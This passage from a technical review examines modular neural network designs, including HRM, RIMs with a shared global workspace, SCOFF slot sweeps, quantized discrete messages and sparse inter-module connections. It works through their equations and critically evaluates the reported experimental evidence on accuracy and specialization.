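The network repeats this cycle and then reads its answer from the high-level state. It can refine the answer over up to 16 such rounds, and during training it receives feedback after each one. HRM solved 40.3% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids.

Wang, Li and colleagues also found that training made the high-level state vary along many more dimensions than the low-level one. By their measure, the high-level state had about 90 effective dimensions after training and the low-level state about 30, compared with 41 and 42 in an untrained network. They describe this evidence for a hierarchy as correlational.

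In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested this more directly in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The Transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning, although HRM used more computation. The repeated rounds mattered far more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score.

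HRM's two levels have separate weights and separate states. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), keeps both states but updates them with one small network. It solved 87.4% of difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82.4% for a version with separate networks and 55.0% for HRM. Merging the two states into one reduced accuracy to 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains that one state holds the current answer and the other the intermediate reasoning, so a single state has to hold both.

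The Tiny Recursive Model also beat HRM on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 44.6%, but that result is harder to attribute to the architecture. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) found that a substantial part of the score came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

A trained network may still depend heavily on its higher module. *Mimir* (2026) reports that in a language model based on HRM, changing the number of low-level updates after training reduced performance gradually, whereas changing the number of high-level updates made the model fail. Lin similarly found that trained RIMs could not work without messages. In both cases, a model trained under the changed conditions might have worked well.

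Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent Transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku, solving 51.4% of puzzles. That figure may overstate the Transformer's accuracy because it comes from the best of several saved versions, the worst of which solved 25.4% of the same test puzzles.

Their interventions also showed that the two levels of HRM have different roles in different tasks. In Sudoku, erasing the high-level state at the last step cut the share of correct cells by 26 points, while erasing the low-level state at any one step lowered it by at most one point. In mazes, the low-level state held the route as it developed. Replacing it with the low-level state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step onward, but the same swap in the high-level state had little effect until the last step.

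## Recurrent modules with a shared workspace

In RIMs and BRIMs, modules in the same layer read directly from one another. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, by Goyal and colleagues, replaces these pairwise messages with a few slots of shared memory. The paper first appeared in 2021, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published a revised version in 2022.

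Most of the RIM design stays the same. The modules still compete for the input, each has its own LSTM or GRU weights, and a single decoder turns their states into an output. A comparison with ordinary RIMs should therefore come close to isolating the effect of the workspace as a whole. However, a better score could come from something other than the narrow channel, because the slots also add memory that lasts from step to step and send messages to inactive modules as well as active ones.

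### One time step

The paper's pseudocode for RIMs, Algorithm 1, starts with selection. Each module attends to the encoded input, and the modules that attend to it most become active. Let aₖ be what active module k takes from the input. The module updates its state as in RIMs:

h̃ₖ = LSTMₖ(hₖ, aₖ)

An inactive module keeps its old state for now, so h̃ₖ = hₖ. The pseudocode leaves out the null element that RIMs use to rank the modules. Without it, each module's attention over the input would sum to 1 and all the modules would tie, so a working version needs the null element or another way to rank them.

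Writing comes next. The slots are the rows of a matrix M, and each slot computes a query from its current contents. The candidates for writing are the vectors aₖ of the active modules, together with the old contents of the slots. If the rows of R are these candidates, the proposed new contents are

M̃ = softmax(MW₁(RW₂)ᵀ / √d) RW₃

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. What a slot already holds therefore affects what it accepts next.

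Two gates, which Goyal and colleagues took from the Relational Memory Core, combine the proposal with the old contents:

x̄ = average over all modules i of relu(xᵢW₄)

G = x̄ + tanh(Mₜ₋₁)

I = sigmoid(GW₅)

F = sigmoid(GW₆)

Mₜ = I × tanh(M̃) + F × Mₜ₋₁

Here xᵢ is the input to module i, relu replaces negative numbers with 0, sigmoid maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and × multiplies element by element. The input gate I sets how much of the proposal enters the slot. The forget gate F sets how much of the old content stays, so a high value means little is forgotten. The two gates do not have to add up to 1, so a slot can keep an old message and add a new one.

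In the broadcast, every module queries the updated slots and adds the result to its state:

hₖ′ = h̃ₖ + softmax(h̃ₖW₇(MₜW₈)ᵀ / √d) MₜW₉

Ordinary RIMs leave an inactive module's state untouched, which probably helped them in the copying task. With a workspace, the broadcast adds something to the state of every module, active or not, at every step. A module can still learn to protect its memory, but being inactive no longer protects it automatically.

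### A worked example

Suppose a network has three modules, A, B and C, and one slot that holds two numbers. A and B are active. A attends to a ball on the left and takes (1, 0) from the input, while B attends to a ball on the right and takes (0, 1). The slot still holds (0.4, 0.4) from earlier steps. To keep the arithmetic short, let the value matrices leave every vector unchanged.

| Candidate | Contents | Scaled score | Weight |
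|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 |
| Module B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 |
| Old slot | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0.090 |

The weighted sum is (0.701, 0.281), and tanh reduces it to (0.605, 0.274). With an input gate of 0.8 and a forget gate of 0.5 for both numbers, the slot becomes

0.8 × (0.605, 0.274) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.4) = (0.684, 0.419)

All three modules then read the slot. Softmax over a single slot always gives it a weight of 1, so each module receives (0.684, 0.419) whatever its query. If C's state was (0.2, −0.3), it becomes (0.884, 0.119), even though C was inactive. With several slots, a module's query can determine which one it reads, but under this equation the module must still read from at least one.

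In the example, 0.2 of the 0.684 in the first position is old content that passed through the forget gate, so a log of the slot's contents is not enough to trace a message. An observer also needs the write weights and gate values, and has to follow them back through several steps. After five steps, about 3% of a message remains if the forget gate is 0.5, and 77% if it is 0.95.

### Two descriptions of the design

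The main text of the paper describes a noticeably different network from Algorithm 1.

| | Main text | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which modules write | Those that best match a slot's query, if the network uses top-k selection | Those that attend most to the current input |
| What they write | Their states | The input they attended to |
| Old slot contents compete with new messages | No | Yes |
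| When the LSTM or GRU update happens | After the broadcast, in every module | Before writing, in active modules only |

The second row matters most. A module's state contains its memory and the results of its computation, but under Algorithm 1 neither enters the workspace directly. The state affects only where the module attends, and the module then writes what it reads there.

Suppose a ball passes behind a curtain while module C tracks its speed. In the main text's version, C can write its estimate to a slot, and the other modules can use it. Under Algorithm 1, C can write only what it takes from the current frame, which does not show the ball. The slots may still hold a record of the input from before the ball disappeared, but not C's estimate.

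If the experiments followed Algorithm 1 exactly, the workspace was closer to a shared summary of the input than to a channel for the modules' results. An observer reading a slot would then learn what the modules had attended to, but not what they had computed from it. In the paper's pseudocode for Transformers, modules write their updated states, so Algorithm 1 may differ because of a shortcut or a mistake. Anyone reimplementing the design has to choose between the two versions, and the choice could affect both accuracy and specialization.

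### Size and cost

The paper's general settings for RIMs are six modules of 85 units each and a workspace of four slots. If each slot holds 32 numbers, as the size of the attention heads implies, the workspace holds 128 numbers and the modules together hold 510, roughly the proportion VanRullen and Kanai proposed.

With six modules and four slots, the workspace requires more attention scores than pairwise communication. If each module compares its query with all six keys, pairwise communication takes 6 × 6 = 36 scores. The workspace takes 48, because the modules need 4 × 6 = 24 scores to write and another 6 × 4 = 24 to read.

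| Communication | 6 modules | 100 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 36 scores | 10,000 scores |
| Workspace with four slots | 48 scores | 800 scores |

With n modules and m slots, pairwise attention needs n² scores and the workspace needs 2mn, so the workspace needs fewer once there are more than twice as many modules as slots. With four slots, that means at least nine modules. The exact counts depend on the version. In ordinary RIMs only the active modules read, so with four of six modules active, the pairwise count falls from 36 to 24. In Algorithm 1 only active modules write, but the slots also attend to each other, which brings the workspace count to 56.

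Goyal and colleagues describe the cost as linear in the number of modules, which holds only if the number of slots stays fixed. A network that kept the ratio of four slots to six modules would need about 67 slots for 100 modules, and its 13,400 scores would exceed the number of pairwise scores. The scores are also only part of the computation, since each module still runs its own LSTM or GRU update.

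The savings matter more in Transformers, where every position in the input is treated as a module. In one test, Goyal and colleagues divided an image into 256 patches and added one position for the answer. Pairwise attention among these 257 positions requires 66,049 scores per attention head in each layer, while a workspace of eight slots requires 4,112.

### Routes around the workspace

Modules are still connected outside the workspace even when it replaces their pairwise messages. They all receive the same encoded input, so two modules can behave in a coordinated way without exchanging a message. The decoder also combines the states of all the modules. If one module represents a ball's position and another represents its speed, the decoder may be able to combine the two itself.

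In video prediction, modules can also exchange information through the decoder's output. Once the true frames run out, the network takes its own predicted frame as the next input, so whatever a module contributes to that frame becomes available to every other module one step later. A full image can carry far more information than the four slots, so limiting the slots does not strictly limit how much the modules can exchange during the rollout.

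Modules also influence each other by competing to become active. A change in module A's state can raise its rank and push module C out of the active set, which affects C's update without any message from A. This competition transmits very little information per step, but it can change the result.

The gates also weaken the limit on which modules can write, because they depend on x̄, the average of the inputs to all the modules, including those that did not win write access. An unselected module's input can therefore affect how much of the selected modules' messages enters a slot and how much old content remains. This influence could be substantial, because each number in the slot has its own gate values.

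These routes complicate the obvious test of clearing the slots in a trained network to see whether its predictions get worse. If the predictions don't get worse, the modules may be coordinating by another route. Worse predictions would show that the slots matter, but not what the modules used them for. He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that researchers rarely check this, and the designs they tested causally include a slot-based workspace.

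### Predicting balls, battles and games

For the bouncing-balls task, Goyal and colleagues gave each network ten true frames and had it predict the next 35. They used videos of four balls, six to eight balls, and three balls with part of the scene hidden. RIMs with a workspace had lower average error over five runs than ordinary RIMs, an LSTM and the Relational Memory Core. The advantage was larger at frame 45 than at frame 30, and larger with six to eight balls than with four. The paper presents these results in a chart, without exact figures.

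The result with more balls is a little surprising, since a crowded scene has more collisions and so should make a narrow channel more limiting. In the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues, ordinary RIMs did worse than an LSTM when both were trained and tested on six to eight balls, so the pairwise design may have left more room for improvement in crowded scenes. Four slots may also be enough if only a few balls collide in any one frame. The predicted frame also passes the position of every ball to every module.

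The Relational Memory Core has the same kind of gated memory slots as RIMs with a workspace, but no separate modules that compete for the input. Its higher error suggests that the extra memory alone does not explain the RIMs' good results, though the two networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

The 2021 version of the paper also has an experiment on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two armies fight. The networks received what several units of one army could see and which actions they took, and had to predict what one of these units would see next. Goyal and colleagues trained them on three combinations of unit types and tested them on two new ones. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs. An F1 score combines the share of units a network finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

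| Network | Small army: unit types | Small army: friendly units | Larger army: unit types | Larger army: friendly units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs | 0.569 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.694 |
| LSTM | 0.627 | 0.846 | 0.497 | 0.712 |
| RIMs with a workspace | 0.687 | 0.853 | 0.538 | 0.740 |

The small army had three units and the larger one had eight. The workspace raised the RIMs' scores for unit types by 0.118 and 0.085, several times the spread of 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. The lead over the LSTM is less certain because it is only 0.007 for friendly units in the small army, which is within the spread.

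In this experiment the workspace had a single slot, so every module received the same broadcast at each step. It still did better than pairwise communication, which lets each module fetch a different message. This is good evidence that a narrower channel does not have to reduce accuracy. The experiment did not test how the workspace would perform if every unit depended on every other, because the effects of an action in the game spread only gradually from the unit that took it.

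Goyal and colleagues included only networks that fit the validation data about as well as theirs did, which ruled out small LSTMs and RIMs. The table therefore mainly compares how well the networks handle new armies. But the paper gives the LSTM's size as 1,200 units in one place and 2,048 in another, so it is unclear how closely the networks match in size.

In the Atari test, the networks learned one game and then another, for 36 pairs of games. The median ratio of the workspace network's score to that of ordinary RIMs was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. These medians don't show in how many pairs the workspace lowered the score, or by how much.

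In these three tests, the workspace did better than pairwise messages on both prediction error and game scores. None of the tests measures specialization. A network might do better on a second game because its modules have divided the work more cleanly, but extra memory or easier training could produce the same improvement.

### Activation maps on MultiMNIST

The most direct evidence on specialization comes from a Transformer rather than a recurrent network. Goyal and colleagues say they combine the workspace with several other modular designs, including BRIMs, but in the ICLR version the appendix on further architectures covers only TIMs, a 2021 design that splits a Transformer's layers into competing modules. The paper therefore reports no numerical results for a workspace combined with the top-down path of BRIMs.

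Goyal and colleagues trained networks to generate images pixel by pixel. Each image contained four independently chosen handwritten digits side by side. Ideally, different modules would handle different digits, or some would handle the digits and others the background. The test loss, where lower is better, was 0.000058 for an ordinary Transformer, 0.000050 for TIMs with pairwise communication and 0.000042 for TIMs with a workspace. These are each network's best results on the test set over 20 passes through the training data, with no measure of spread, so the differences may be somewhat exaggerated.

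Goyal and colleagues then plotted which of the four modules were active at each pixel in the sixth layer for the first four test images, and judged the maps by eye. With so few images and no score, it is hard to rule out that the maps are unusually clear examples, or that another training run would divide the image differently.

A simple measure would be how accurately one can predict the digit or the background from the active modules alone, over the whole test set. Even if accuracy were high, a masking test like the one on RIMs would be needed to show what each module does.

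The workspace in this experiment was also larger than the modules' combined state at any one position in the image. It had two slots of 160 numbers each, or 320 in total, while the four modules had 40 numbers each, or 160 in total. The modules still competed for access, but a shortage of space cannot explain any specialization in the maps. The task requires little coordination between digits, since each one is independent of the rest.

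Later researchers have also added workspaces to networks that were already trained. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) mentions one that connects vision and language networks with frozen weights, and another, the Global Key-Value Workspace, inside pretrained language models. Because these designs start with specialized networks, they cannot test whether a narrow channel causes modules to specialize.

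### Resetting the slots

Goyal and colleagues credit part of the workspace's success to persistence, meaning that the slots keep their contents from one stage of computation to the next. A slot's existing contents can then be used to filter new information. They tested this on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of simple pictures with questions such as which shape is closest to the red object.

The network was again a Transformer, with its four layers taking the place of time steps and each input position acting as a module. It learned significantly more slowly when Goyal and colleagues reset the slots at every layer. This is evidence that persistence helps in that setting, but a slot can carry its contents over only three times in four layers, compared with 44 times in a 45-frame video. Over that many steps, persistence might help recurrent modules more, or it might fill their slots with outdated information.

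The same experiment also tested whether an extra round of communication could explain the improvement. A slot can combine messages from several modules before any module reads it, so what a module reads can depend on three or more modules at once. Applying pairwise attention twice in each layer also allows this. That version did clearly worse than the workspace, which suggests that an extra round is not enough to explain the improvement.

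A third version had both the workspace and ordinary pairwise attention, and it too did worse than the workspace alone. Of the paper's comparisons, this one most directly supports restricting communication, because adding an unrestricted channel made the results worse. The comparison used one small dataset, though, and the larger network may have done worse because it was harder to train.

Other Transformer tests give less support to tighter limits. On CATER, where a network has to locate an object that other objects may cover, an ordinary Transformer was right 70.8% of the time. A workspace reached 71.3% with soft competition and 71.1% with top-k selection, which allowed only five positions to write. In language modeling, however, top-k selection did better than soft competition. Goyal and colleagues also chose most of their visual tasks because only a few parts of the input matter, and a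 small workspace should do well on such tasks.

The missing experiment for recurrent modules is to reset the slots at every time step in RIMs with a workspace. If the network still beat ordinary RIMs on the bouncing balls, the shared channel would explain most of the improvement. If its advantage disappeared, the improvement probably came from the additional memory.

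## Fewer slots and discrete messages

Varying how much the modules can exchange while keeping the design fixed tests the effect of a narrow channel more directly than comparing a workspace with pairwise messages, which also changes the design. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of workspace slots. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2021) instead restricted messages to a fixed vocabulary.

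### SCOFF

The slot experiment used SCOFF (schema/object-file factorization), the model from *Object Files and Schemata*. Its modules, called object files, each have a recurrent state meant to track one object. They have no update weights of their own and instead share a small set of schemata, each a complete set of GRU weights.

At each time step, the object files first compete for regions of the image. A softmax runs across the object files at every position, so when one attends more to a position, the others attend less. Each object file then computes an update with every schema and keeps the update that best matches a query from its previous state. With four object files and four schemata, the network computes 16 candidate updates and discards 12. Finally, the object files read from one another by pairwise attention.

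The shared weights make the object files interchangeable. They can divide the balls among themselves, but only the schemata can specialize in different skills. In a simple case, with videos of a single ball that accelerated, moved steadily or wandered at random, each of three schemata came to handle one type of motion.

Sharing rules also helped on an adding task. The networks learned to add two or four numbers in sequences of 50 steps, then had to add ten in sequences of 200. SCOFF's error was 0.05, compared with 0.89 for RIMs and 11.4 for an LSTM.

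### Scoring the division of balls

Goyal and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how cleanly SCOFF assigned balls to object files. The ARI compares two ways of grouping the same items, which in an image are usually pixels. One grouping is by the ball each pixel belongs to, and the other is by the object file that accounts for it.

The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs of items on which the groupings agree, either by putting both items together or by separating them. Some agreement arises by chance, so the adjusted version subtracts it:

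ARI = (Rand index − expected index) / (1 − expected index)

The expected index is the average index over random shuffles of the items that keep the group sizes fixed. A perfect match scores 1, and a random assignment scores about 0.

Suppose two balls cover three pixels each. One object file takes all of the first ball and one pixel of the second, and another takes the remaining two pixels. This grouping agrees with the true one on 10 of the 15 pixel pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.67. Chance would give 0.51, so the ARI is 0.16 / 0.49, or about 0.32. One wrong pixel lowers the score this much because there are only six.

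A high ARI means that different object files account for different balls. It doesn't show that an object file could predict its ball without messages from the others.

### The slot sweep

Goyal and colleagues replaced SCOFF's pairwise communication with a workspace of two to ten slots. They tested the networks on bouncing balls and measured the mean squared error of the predictions.

| Communication | ARI | Prediction error |
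|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace, 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace, 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace, 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace, 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace, 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

They conclude that performance decreases as the number of slots increases, and that this supports using a channel with limited bandwidth. The results fit that conclusion only from five slots upward. Going from two slots to five raised the ARI almost sixfold and cut the error by three quarters. The narrowest workspace was the worst network in the table, with an error 63% higher than pairwise communication.

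Bandwidth does not explain the fall at the upper end very well either. The ARI dropped by only 0.024 when the number of slots rose 60%, from five to eight, but by 0.540 when it rose 25%, from eight to ten. If extra capacity harmed the division of labor, the larger increase would probably have lowered the ARI more. The difference may instead come from training, with some networks learning a clean division of the balls and others failing to.

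The published margins could help decide between these explanations. The margin is 0.085 for the ARI with four slots and at most 0.007 for every other ARI. If the margins describe variation between separately trained networks, the drop at ten slots is not due to chance in training. But Goyal and colleagues do not say what the margins measure or how many networks they trained.

They also do not say which ball videos they used, which affects what counts as narrow. The original SCOFF experiments used four object files for four balls and eight for six to eight balls. With four object files, the best workspace, which had five slots, would have had more slots than modules. It could still have been narrow in total size. At the 32 numbers per slot of the RIMs settings and the 100 units per object file of the original SCOFF, five slots hold 160 numbers, while four object files hold 400. Ten slots hold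 320, still less than the object files combined, yet the ten-slot network did little better than pairwise communication.

The six networks rank in the same order by ARI and by prediction error. Dividing the balls cleanly may improve prediction, but a network that trains well for any other reason could also score well on both.

The results from this one dataset show that the number of slots can matter a great deal and that a workspace of intermediate size can beat pairwise messages, but they do not establish that scarcity is the reason. One test would be to vary the number of balls. If the best number of slots rises with the number of balls, the slots may be used to store information about the balls. Another test would be to double the number of slots and halve their size, which would keep total capacity the same.

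In SCOFF, by contrast, extra schemata are not always a problem. A network with ten schemata used only four of them for six to eight balls, and it predicted about as well as a network that had only four.

### Messages from a codebook

Discrete-Valued Neural Communication narrows the channel by quantizing each message, which reduces its precision. It cuts the message vector into G segments and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook of L vectors, which the network learns during training. All modules and segments share the same codebook.

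Suppose the message (0.9, 0.2, −0.7, 0.1) is split into two segments, and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first segment, (0.9, 0.2), becomes (1, 0), and the second, (−0.7, 0.1), becomes (−1, 0), so the receiver gets (1, 0, −1, 0). Small changes to the original message usually leave this result unchanged.

Specifying one of L entries takes log₂ L bits, so the whole message carries at most

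G × log₂ L bits

The example carries 2 × 2 = 4 bits. Doubling the number of segments doubles the capacity, while doubling the codebook adds one bit per segment. Liu and colleagues' illustration uses 15 segments and 30 codes, which gives 73.6 bits. Their settings for RIMs imply vectors of 300 numbers, or 9,600 bits at 32 bits per number. Quantizing such a vector this way would cut its capacity by a factor of about 130.

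Choosing the nearest entry is a jump, and jumps have no useful gradient for training. Liu and colleagues therefore copy the gradient past the quantization step, as if the message had gone through unchanged. They also add two terms to the training loss:

(1/G) × sum over segments of (‖sg(s) − e‖² + 0.25 × ‖s − sg(e)‖²)

Here s is a segment, e is its nearest entry, and sg marks a vector that the training procedure treats as fixed. The first term moves the entry toward the segment, and the second moves the segment toward the entry.

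### What the theory covers

Liu and colleagues argue that discrete messages should generalize better, and they prove a bound. For n independent samples of a message, the gap between the average result on those samples and the true average is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

α × √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where α is the largest possible value of the result. G ln L is the message's capacity in bits multiplied by 0.69. With 15 segments, 30 codes, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05α. Their corresponding bound for a continuous message of 300 numbers is at least 0.36α.

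However, this bound applies to each possible message separately. The bound on a network's total error depends on the number of possible messages, which in this example is 30¹⁵, or about 10²². No dataset is large enough to make that bound informative. Both bounds also assume that new samples come from the same distribution as the training samples, but the experiments mostly test networks under changed conditions. The case for discrete messages therefore depends on the experiments.

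### Quantized messages in RIMs

For RIMs, Liu and colleagues used six modules with four active. Their only change to the architecture was to quantize what each module receives from the others. In one task, the network added numbers, then waited through dummy inputs before giving the sum. They trained it with 500 dummy inputs and tested it with 1,000. Quantizing the messages significantly reduced the error in the longer test.

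The other task was the MNIST test on images of unfamiliar sizes. The paper describes the improvement on this task as moderate and clearest when the images differed most from those in training. It presents both results only in charts, without exact figures.

On the adding task, RIMs with quantized inputs or quantized updates to the recurrent state also outperformed ordinary RIMs, but by much less than RIMs with quantized messages. Some of the benefit may therefore come from rounding in general, which makes a network less sensitive to small disturbances, while the rest seems specific to communication.

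None of these tests measures how specialized the components are. Liu and colleagues treat specialization more as a precondition, warning that there is less reason to use discrete messages if the components are not well specialized.

Discrete messages could make a network easier to trace. An observer can log each message as a short list of code numbers, count how often each code occurs, and swap one code for another. But in this version of RIMs, attention blends the messages from all the modules before quantization, so the log would show what a module received but not which modules sent it. The same code may also mean different things to different modules, or in different segments.

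### Gains and missing gains in other networks

Liu and colleagues published exact figures for Transformers on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about one, two and three objects.

| Messages | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 97.8 | 76.0 | 57.3 |
| 16 segments | 98.0 | 84.0 | 61.3 |
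| 8 segments | 98.8 | 88.0 | 62.7 |
| 1 segment | 98.5 | 80.5 | 58.5 |

If the codebook was the same size throughout, single-segment messages carried one sixteenth as many bits as 16-segment messages. As in the slot sweep, the best result came from the middle of the range. All three quantized versions did better on average than continuous messages, but the single-segment result for two objects has a spread of 7.5 points, which is larger than its advantage. For one object, the gains are at most one point, probably because the continuous Transformer was already close to perfect.

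Another experiment used graph neural networks, in which each object has a node and the nodes exchange messages along edges. The networks predicted how objects would move in eight Atari games, under test conditions that differed from training. Quantizing the messages raised the average score in every game. In Pong, the score roughly doubled, from 0.144 to 0.297.

Liu and colleagues report significant gains in six games and marginal ones in the other two, but only five of the gains are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for Ms. Pac-Man and Berzerk are slightly above it, at 0.052 and 0.066. The p-value for Boxing is 0.69, which is no evidence of a gain.

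Liu and colleagues chose tasks that favored the method, because communication matters in them and its content can be described in discrete terms, such as whether an object is blocked. A task that requires modules to exchange precise speeds or angles would be a harder test.

### Letting the network choose the precision

A fixed codebook gives every message the same capacity, even though some situations need more detail than others. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) gives the network a pool of quantizers with different numbers of segments (G) and codes (L). Attention selects a quantizer for each message by comparing a query from the message with each quantizer's learned key. A penalty proportional to G ln L discourages the network from using more bits than necessary.

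In a hierarchical version, the message passes through all the quantizers in order from most segments to fewest, and attention then picks one of the outputs.

They tested both versions in a graph neural network that predicted movement in seven Atari games and a grid world called Shapes. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Continuous | Fixed | Adaptive | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.170 | 0.177 |
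| BankHeist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| Shapes | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.692 |
| Space Invaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

Liu and colleagues report that dynamic quantization beat fixed quantization on seven of the eight tasks. This count uses the better of the two dynamic versions for each task; each version alone won on six. Many of the differences are also smaller than the spread between results. In Alien, for example, dynamic quantization gained 0.018 over fixed quantization, with a spread of 0.075.

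In the 2022 experiments, fixed quantization did worse than continuous messages on BankHeist, Ms. Pac-Man and, very slightly, Shapes. In the 2021 experiments, it had improved the average score on BankHeist and Ms. Pac-Man. The continuous network scored 0.82 on BankHeist in 2021 and 0.40 in 2022, so the two setups clearly differ, and the effect of quantization on any single game may not be robust.

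The clearest failure is Ms. Pac-Man, where both dynamic versions scored more than 60% below the continuous network, possibly because they used too little capacity. Across the eight tasks, the dynamic network tended to use tighter messages where its predictions were worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard tasks may need stronger regularization, or that the network may use too few bits when training is difficult. The second explanation fits Ms. Pac-Man better, because regularization should have improved the score.

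They also tested messages between cooperating agents. The dynamic quantizers had one, two or four segments and 16, 64 or 256 codes, so a message could carry from 4 to 32 bits. The fixed baseline had one segment and 16 codes, or 4 bits. Both dynamic versions, one hierarchical and one simpler, outperformed the baseline when three agents had to cover three landmarks. When a team had to avoid moving ghosts, the hierarchical version outperformed the baseline and the simpler one matched it.

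Because the baseline had the smallest capacity in the pool, these wins could come from having more bits rather than from choosing how many to use. A fairer comparison would include a fixed quantizer with 32 bits and another that matches the average number of bits the dynamic network used.

The theory gives little reason to expect a gain from choosing among quantizers at these sizes. Liu and colleagues' bound for dynamic quantization includes a penalty that grows with the number of quantizers. With all nine combinations in the pool and δ = 0.05, this penalty alone would exceed the whole generalization term for a fixed 32-bit message at any sample size. Choosing among quantizers could still help by lowering the training error.

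Liu and colleagues improved performance on some tasks by adding an option to send the message without quantization. The penalty treated this option as a codebook of a billion entries, or about 30 bits per segment, so training strongly favored quantized messages unless the extra precision was useful.

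## Two recurrent networks joined by few connections

The slot sweep varied how much the modules could exchange, but nobody knows how much they needed to exchange to predict the balls. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London built a test in which the required amount is known. Ordinary weighted connections link two recurrent modules, without a workspace or attention, and the number of connections sets the bandwidth.

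### A task that needs one bit

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) gave each of two modules its own MNIST digit. Together the modules had to name the first digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second otherwise. For example, the answer is 3 for a 3 and a 7, and 8 for a 3 and an 8.

Each module can recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit for odd or even. Both modules then have enough information to determine which should answer. Each module has its own output layer, and the network takes its answer from the module with the more confident output.

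The modules need not divide the work this way, because each can recognize both digits if enough information passes between them. Each module had 100 units, all connected to one another, and processed its digit for five time steps. Its state followed the equation for the simplest recurrent network, with the term Sgₜ₋₁ added inside the tanh, where g is the other module's state and S contains the connections from that module. Béna and Goodman varied the number of nonzero entries in S from one to all 10,000, with the same number in each direction. Training replaced any connection that weakened to zero with a new one chosen at random, so the network also learned which units to connect.

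### The measures and the score

Béna and Goodman (2021) measured specialization in three ways. In the retraining measure, they froze a trained module and trained a new output layer to identify one of the digits from the module's state. This would normally be too easy, because even an untrained module's state contains much of the original image, so they put a layer of only five units between the module and its output and retrained only the weights after that layer.

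The weight-mask measure searches for the 5% of the network's weights that best predict one digit when all other weights are switched off, then calculates what share of them lies in each module. The correlation measure compares a module's states for pairs of inputs in which one digit stays the same and the other changes. A module specialized in the first digit should have similar states whenever that digit is the same.

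Each measure gives a module one value for its own digit and one for the other module's digit. The 2021 score combines them as

(own − other) / (own + other)

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, changed the score to allow for guessing. If b is the value expected by chance, each value M first becomes

(M − b) / (1 − b)

A module's score is its adjusted value for the first digit minus its adjusted value for the second. The network's score is half the difference between the two modules' scores, so module scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give a network score of 0.5.

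Suppose a new output layer identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 50% of the time. The 2021 score is 0.45 / 1.45 = 0.31. With ten digits, chance is 10%, so the accuracies adjusted for chance are 0.94 and 0.44, and the 2025 score is 0.50. The table compares the scores for other cases, where the second module mirrors the first.

| What the module's state reveals | Own digit correct | Other digit correct | 2021 score | 2025 score |
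|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own digit | 100% | 10% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Its own digit, and whether the other is odd or even | 100% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Its own digit, and much about the other | 95% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Both digits | 95% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second row shows the ideal division of labor, but neither formula gives it a full score. The 2021 experiment left out some pairs of digits to balance the task, which would change its scores somewhat. Under the 2025 formula, a score of 0 can mean either that both modules identify both digits or that one module identifies both and the other identifies neither.

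The 2025 paper also replaces the weight mask with an ablation measure, which is how much harder each digit becomes to identify when one module's state is erased. None of these measures shows what passed along the connections, so they help little with traceability.

### Less than one connection per unit

In the 2021 experiment, the retraining and correlation measures began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections existed, which is fewer than 100 in each direction, or less than one incoming connection per unit on average. The weight-mask measure began to rise at a higher share of connections, but it rose little until the share fell below about 11%. With 18% of the possible connections, all three measures showed little or no specialization.

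Network scientists would still call a network with 18% of these connections quite modular. Their usual index of structural modularity is Q, which for two equal modules is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

where p is the share of possible connections between the modules that exist. Q is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when none does. At 18% it is 0.35, and at 1% it is already 0.49, so nearly all the specialization appears in the last hundredth of the scale.

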